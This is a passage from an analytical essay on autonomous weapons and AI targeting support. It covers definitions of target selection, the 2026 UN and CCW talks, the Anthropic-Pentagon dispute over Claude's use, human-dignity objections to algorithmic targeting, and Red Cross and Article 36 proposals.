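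Designers can change the default in an autonomous weapon too. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Sari considers what a weapon should do about legal duties that arise only after launch. It could return control to a person and send its sensor data, but Sari considers this too slow to be useful. It could make the legal assessment itself, but current machines cannot do this well enough where civilians are at risk. Or it could break off whenever an attack would raise a legal question it cannot answer. Returning control would restore a person's option to refrain. Breaking off would save some people without restoring that option, but it would not save the water carrier, whose case raises no such question.

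### What counts as selecting a target

The law has to classify these systems as either decision support or autonomous weapons, and under most definitions the classification depends on whether the machine selects the target. Sari's working paper identifies two meanings of "select". The first covers both the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy vehicles, and the machine's discovery of a particular vehicle. In this sense, no weapon selects a target entirely by itself. The second covers only the machine's part, so a definition that uses it ignores what people contributed. Sari proposes asking instead which tasks people complete before launch and which they leave to the machine.

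Sari treats determining the specific person or object as the decisive task in selecting a target. If people have done that, the weapon is not selecting its target, even if it later has to recognise it. This test is close to what the choice argument requires, because nobody can decide to spare a particular man without knowing which man it is. The two can give different results when time passes between approval and attack, or when a person supervises the machine. By Sari's test, the officer selected the forty men she approved at breakfast, though she cannot reconsider any of them at dusk. The test also counts the man on the supervisor's screen as selected by the machine, even though the supervisor can still save him.

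Before the final session of the UN experts' group in 2026, Sari urged it to drop the verb "identify" and define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets. If the definition also included "identify", an army might avoid it by giving a person a token part in one of the three functions. An analyst could mark every vehicle in a valley as hostile, for instance, and leave the weapon to decide which ones to destroy. The experts kept all three verbs in September. The chair's understandings partly close this gap, because under them a weapon counts as autonomous even if people gave it the category of target.

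The exception in those understandings for a specific group that people chose beforehand could apply to the Zaporizhzhia attack. If Russian planners had decided to destroy the tanks at that station, they could argue that they had chosen a specific group and that the drone merely attacked the nearest one. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves room for the same argument. An attack that newspapers described as fully autonomous might therefore fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons, depending on what the planners knew about the station. A supervised system, however, appears to fall inside the UN definition because it can attack without human intervention. Shany and Shereshevsky's standard reverses this result, because a supervisor provides the control they ask for and nobody could stop the drone over the petrol station.

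In September, states also changed what the rules would require of weapons that meet the definition. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text affirms that human judgement and control are needed to comply with international law. But states removed references to the weapons' design and development, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Sari had relied on an earlier version of those requirements as the test for delegating a task to a machine. Under that test, an operator should be able to anticipate how the machine will perform the task and account for it afterwards. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement, and that it and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules.

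### The mandate for 2028

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the text at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. They gave the experts' group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. About 100 countries wanted binding rules sooner. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Two diplomats told Politico that Britain also resisted a binding treaty, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

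The Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Its proposal separates the cases by what the weapon attacks as well as by who selects the target. It would prohibit the drone over the water carrier's field, and the border guns if they fire without approval. It would restrict, but not ban, a Phalanx that shoots at missiles. Being strict about weapons that target people makes sense under the choice argument, because only people can be shown mercy. But such a ban might not cover a drone that targets trucks and kills the drivers, who also lose any chance that somebody will spare them.

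### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can set their own limits on how their AI models are used. In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was already running inside Maven, and the Pentagon wanted terms that would let it use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

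The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do at that moment than about who should decide. American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise when they design and launch a weapon. The military could therefore use autonomous weapons while keeping a promise to obey the law and existing policy, and Semafor reported in June that the United States was pushing to field them.

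Anthropic's line allowed Claude to help nominate targets in Iran as long as people approved the strikes, but Villar objects that such approval may involve very little judgement. The line is also unclear for supervised systems. A person who has ten seconds to press a Stop button is not out of the loop *entirely*, so a narrow reading would permit the weapon, even though the machine selects and engages the target exactly as it would without her.

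Anthropic's stated reason concerns what the models can do reliably, so it would not settle whether such cases respect human dignity, and it might eventually stop applying as models improve. Shany and Shereshevsky's objection would still apply, because they already assume a machine that obeys the law.

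## Whether a person's power to refuse answers the other dignity objections

Shany and Shereshevsky claim only that their own objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to decision support. Four older objections remain: that a machine cannot value life, that the target becomes a thing, that killing requires human deliberation, and that a machine cannot show mercy. With decision support, a person approves every attack, but this may not answer all four objections, because that person may know nothing about the target except a score of 91 and a point on a map. This ignorance matters more for some objections than for others.

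### Valuing a life known only as a score

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) combines the lenient and strict readings of this objection. It says that whoever kills must be able to understand the value of a human life and must also consider the worth of the individual victim. The operator on the night shift meets the first requirement simply because she is human, but she may well fail the second.

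The second requirement is very demanding, and more information would not guarantee that people met it. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes an American intelligence source on the people whom special forces hunted with armed drones. Analysts followed some of these people for so long that they stopped using their names, and each became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. The analysts had far more information than a score, but by this account it did not make them value the people they were watching.

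Defenders of decision support can also argue that the operator doesn't need the details. If all human beings have the same inherent worth, an operator who knows that her approval will kill a human being already knows what his life is worth. Seeing his face and his buckets might change her mind about killing him, but it would tell her nothing more about his worth. This seems right, and it makes the objection about valuing life the easiest of the four for defenders of decision support to answer. Even a formal option to refuse is enough, as long as the operator understands that pressing Approve kills someone. A screen that lists forty reference numbers beside a "select all" box could make that easy to forget.

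A critic might reply that the person who authorises an attack should also feel the weight of what she is doing. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the Red Cross's blog, objects that the person who authorises an autonomous attack never has to look at the killing. Most artillery crews never have to either, so this is an objection to machines in particular only if it is about how carefully people decide, which the deliberation objection covers.

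### How a person becomes a profile

An operator's approval comes at the end of a process that may have begun with surveillance of a whole population. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a program that an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented in February 2023 as a tool for finding new terrorists. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Like other programs of this kind, it scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known suspects. It uses positive unlabelled learning, in which analysts label only the known suspects, although some of the unlabelled people also belong to an armed group.

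Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, wrote a book in 2021 about a very similar "target machine". The features that could raise a person's score included social contacts, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and frequent changes of phone or address. During the war, the Israeli military also tracked more than a million phones to see how many residents had left each of 620 sections of Gaza. Outsiders don't know which features Lavender uses. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* describes it as supervised learning from labelled data, but even the method is uncertain.

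With unlabelled data, a score can be hard to interpret. For any group of people who share the same features,

share with a label = share who are members × share of those members whom analysts have labelled

Suppose analysts have labelled 9 per cent of the people who often change phones as members. If they have labelled only a tenth of the actual members among these people, then 90 per cent of these people are members. If they have labelled half, only 18 per cent are. The program receives the same 9 per cent figure in both cases. A man's score can therefore depend on how closely the army watched people like him, which has nothing to do with what he has done.

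The British organisation Article 36 believes that AI-based targeting threatens dignity whether or not a person approves the strike. In its March 2026 paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on rules. They fear that these systems treat people en masse as "objects to be processed" and label whole societies for the purposes of violence. They say that AI-driven targeting and autonomous weapons both threaten legal frameworks built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making".

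But human analysts also choose targets by pattern. In a 2019 briefing for Article 36, Maya Brehm discusses American "signature strikes", in which drones attacked groups of men who showed characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities nobody knew. People took part in the decision to make each strike. An analyst who compiles a file from satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports also knows the target only as a set of records. Renic and Schwarz accept that armies have always sorted people into categories, and a uniform exists partly to make this easier. Software that spots a uniformed soldier in drone video classifies him much as a sentry would, so the objection has little force in that case.

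The objection has more force against programs that score everyone. An analyst usually opens a file because something has drawn attention to a person, but these programs also rate people whom nobody suspects. Human Rights Watch compares this to predictive policing and argues that it creates a presumption that people are targets, although the law presumes them to be civilians. Brehm adds that people who use force should be able to explain briefly how the data led to a classification. This requirement is a weaker basis for distinguishing software from analysts, since some programs can give reasons and some analysts have only a hunch.

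The operator's power to refuse comes too late to prevent the profiling. She can do nothing for most of the people the program scores, because they never appear on her screen. But she can make a difference to the killing. If she watches the water carrier for several minutes before deciding, he lives or dies because of her own judgment of him, even though the profile led her to him. An effective option to refuse can therefore answer the objection to killing someone as a thing, but not the objection to mass profiling.

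Some people would call mass profiling a violation of privacy rather than dignity. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, argue that mass surveillance to build the datasets behind these systems engages the rights to privacy and non-discrimination whether or not the systems are used in a war. This supports treating the surveillance as a separate wrong. But the purpose of the data also matters, because profiling people to find some to kill differs from a bank scoring its customers, even though the bank may also invade their privacy.

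### Approving a conclusion and reaching it

A head of department who signs a report written by her staff can make its conclusions her own if she understands the reasons for them and would have refused to sign if those reasons were bad. If she signs without reading, she is still responsible for the report, but she has not judged its conclusions. An operator who receives a score without reasons is closer to the department head who signs without reading, however long she studies the score.

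The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, where it describes a person who launches an attack solely because of the software's output as a human rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that such systems substitute statistical inference for the qualitative judgements the law demands. Both organisations are mainly concerned with whether attacks are lawful. The deliberation objection also concerns whether a lawful attack is warranted. A score is even less useful for deciding that, because the operator can know how likely it is that the water carrier is a soldier without knowing whether there is any point in killing him tonight.

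A formal option to refuse therefore fails to answer this objection. An effective option gives the operator the chance to deliberate, but she still has to take it. Even with a full file, an hour to decide and complete authority to refuse, she could approve the strike after a glance.

The strongest reply is that the deliberation can happen earlier. Commanders may have thought hard about which people to attack, and lawyers may have reviewed the criteria, so the operator only needs to catch the exceptions. But if earlier deliberation is enough, as Heyns allowed, the objection does not count against a carefully launched drone either, and the operator's approval adds nothing. If someone must consider the particular target, an operator who clicks Approve without considering him does not answer the objection.

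*Programmed to Obey* argues that choosing to follow a machine can be an exercise of agency, but this is not enough to answer the other dignity objections. An operator might study the software carefully, conclude that it is reliable and then approve 400 nominations in a row without deliberating about any of the people nominated.

### What an operator must notice to show mercy

*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 essay in The Strategy Bridge by C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College, suggests that mercy requires the freedom to work out what is relevant while considering a case. Judges have this freedom, which leaves room for compassion, whereas a machine's designers must settle what is relevant beforehand. Pfaff adds that a machine may learn to recognise many relevant facts about a target, but these will be reasons to harm the person rather than to hold back.

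A typical nomination likewise shows the score, the position and the suggested weapon because they help someone carry out an attack. Engineers could add a field for reasons to hold fire, but nobody would have thought to include a man holding up his trousers. The operator can be moved by something nobody anticipated only if they have information that the software has not sorted.

Software can even make a reason for mercy look like a reason to attack. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes a program that looks for temporary command centres and may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data do not reflect local religious practices. Three soldiers burying a friend might then appear as a meeting of commanders, and the operator would have to see the grave to recognise the mistake.

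Mercy is possible at a distance. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge the many accounts of drone use that emphasise its intimacy and psychological strain. With good video, decision support could even give the water carrier a better chance of mercy than artillery did. If the operator has only a formal option to refuse, she might still let him live, but she could hardly do so out of pity for anything in his situation. A formal option is therefore compatible with the choice argument but does not answer the objection about mercy.

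For someone who accepts the premises of all four objections, the results are as follows.

| Objection | Autonomous weapon | Decision support with a formal option | Decision support with an effective option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot value life | Stands | Answered, if the operator understands that approval kills a person | Answered |
| The target becomes a thing | Stands | Stands | Answered for the killing, but not for mass profiling |
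| Killing requires deliberation | Stands, unless deliberation before launch is enough | Stands, unless earlier deliberation is enough | Answered only if the operator uses the option |
| A machine cannot show mercy | Stands | Stands, apart from a bare chance of being spared | Answered |

### When killing becomes routine

An operator who uses her power to refuse well on the first night may stop using it after a thousand approvals. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, fear that AI targeting wears down restraint in this way even when people approve every strike. They wrote about the Gospel, an Israeli system that nominates buildings as targets, and think it is a mistake to be reassured by having people in the loop. They care about "humanity", meaning a commitment to decency and restraint.

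Their argument draws on a 1973 article by the psychologist Herbert Kelman about how people come to take part in mass violence. Kelman identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation means people defer to an authority and act "without really making a decision". Routinisation breaks the work into small, repeated tasks, so people concentrate on the details and have fewer occasions to ask what they are doing. Dehumanisation deprives victims of human status, and the people who harm them can also lose their sense of acting for themselves.

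All three could affect the operator on the night shift. She treats the software's nominations as authoritative because it seems to have more information than she does. Her task is to clear a list that identifies people by reference number. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz apply the same ideas to autonomous weapons and argue that systematic killing degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out.

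Renic and Schwarz's own examples show that none of this requires AI. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to treat anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. Barack Obama later said the machinery of the American drone programme had become "too easy", and that he had needed to remind people it was not target practice. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic killing is older than autonomous weapons, but think the technology accelerates its worst features.

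This history is good evidence that routines can erode restraint, but weaker evidence that the software does. The body count rewarded killing, but an army could use AI without such a reward. Renic and Schwarz do not compare similar units with and without the software, which would be the best test. They write that AI targeting will always make restraint difficult because armies build it for speed and scale. That is a reasonable prediction about an army that wants as many targets as possible, but commanders could choose a slower pace.

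Better information can also protect people. In a study cited by Renic and Schwarz, Larry Lewis found that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Software that corrected even some of those errors would save many lives. The ICRC says that decision support could track civilians, recognise protective emblems and help choose less destructive weapons, and that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm in real wars, where the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Both could be right, because a program can make each strike more accurate while the number of strikes rises.

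### Respect for persons as a test of both systems

Pfaff's essay applies the same test to decision support and autonomous weapons. It starts from Robert Sparrow's view that respect requires a relationship in which the killer recognises the person killed as a person and takes that into account. An autonomous weapon breaks this relationship. People who act on the output of decision support can maintain it, but Pfaff notes that the machine still comes between them and the target when it takes over part of the decision.

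The essay then argues that a broken relationship does not necessarily make using autonomous weapons wrong. Pfaff borrows the political theorist Arthur Applbaum's principle that if following a rule sometimes benefits a person and never harms them, those who follow it can be said to act for that person's sake. By this reasoning, if AI makes attacks more precise and exposes nobody to greater risk, using it shows respect for the people it affects, even if the machine makes every decision. Pfaff therefore rejects the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves.

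The condition that nobody faces greater risk is hard to meet. The water carrier faces more risk if the software finds him when human scouts would have missed him, so an army can hardly claim to be using it for his sake. The principle fits civilians better, but even they may not all benefit. Suppose 100 civilians in a town each have a 10 per cent chance of dying in an attack. With new software, 95 of them face a 2 per cent risk, but the other five, whose phone habits resemble those of fighters, face a 60 per cent risk. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 4.9, but those five people face six times their original risk.

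Pfaff could answer that nobody knows beforehand who the five will be, so everyone's risk falls from 10 to 4.9 per cent. That answer works if the extra risk falls at random, but not if the army can predict that it will fall on young men who often move house. The problem arises for both autonomous weapons and decision support, but an operator with an effective option to refuse has a chance to notice that one of the five is a civilian.

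### What Article 36 and the Red Cross propose

According to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, states have left these systems largely unregulated. Joris and colleagues report that a United Nations meeting on military AI in June 2026 ended without consensus on the next steps for the discussion, and that the United States and Israel did not actively take part.

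Article 36 wants states to halt AI target recommendations before they write the rules. The Red Cross would allow decision support under conditions, and its 2025 submission includes 16 preliminary recommendations. One would forbid armies to feed the software's recommendations directly into autonomous weapons that target people. This is relevant to the objection about valuing life because it would keep someone who understands what a death means between the software's recommendation and the strike.

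The two organisations differ most over data. Article 36 says that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems and that companies should have to protect it. This right addresses mass profiling, but an army has little reason to honour a refusal from someone who may be an enemy. If few people refused, refusing might look suspicious, as changing phones can. The companies' duty to protect the right seems more practical. The ICRC wants datasets to be ethically sourced, but also to include civilians' movements and behaviour so that the software makes fewer mistakes. Collecting more of this data might save civilians but also subject them to more of the surveillance that Article 36 opposes.

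Both sets of proposals would help with deliberation. The Red Cross says users must never rely on the software's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and must check it against all other intelligence that is reasonably available. Article 36 is stricter and would not let the output be the primary basis for a decision about life and death. If the only other evidence were one ambiguous phone call, an officer might satisfy the Red Cross's rule but not Article 36's.

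The two Red Cross recommendations most useful for mercy are that designers present information so that users can challenge the output without being overwhelmed, and that armies deliberately slow down at some points to leave time for thought. These measures would give the operator information and time, but she also needs permission to spare someone whom the law allows her to attack. Brehm notes in a briefing for Article 36 that people who decide on an attack can choose not to carry it out, even against a valid target. An army could write that permission into an operator's standing orders, but neither Article 36 in its 2026 statement nor the Red Cross in its recommendations expressly asks for this.
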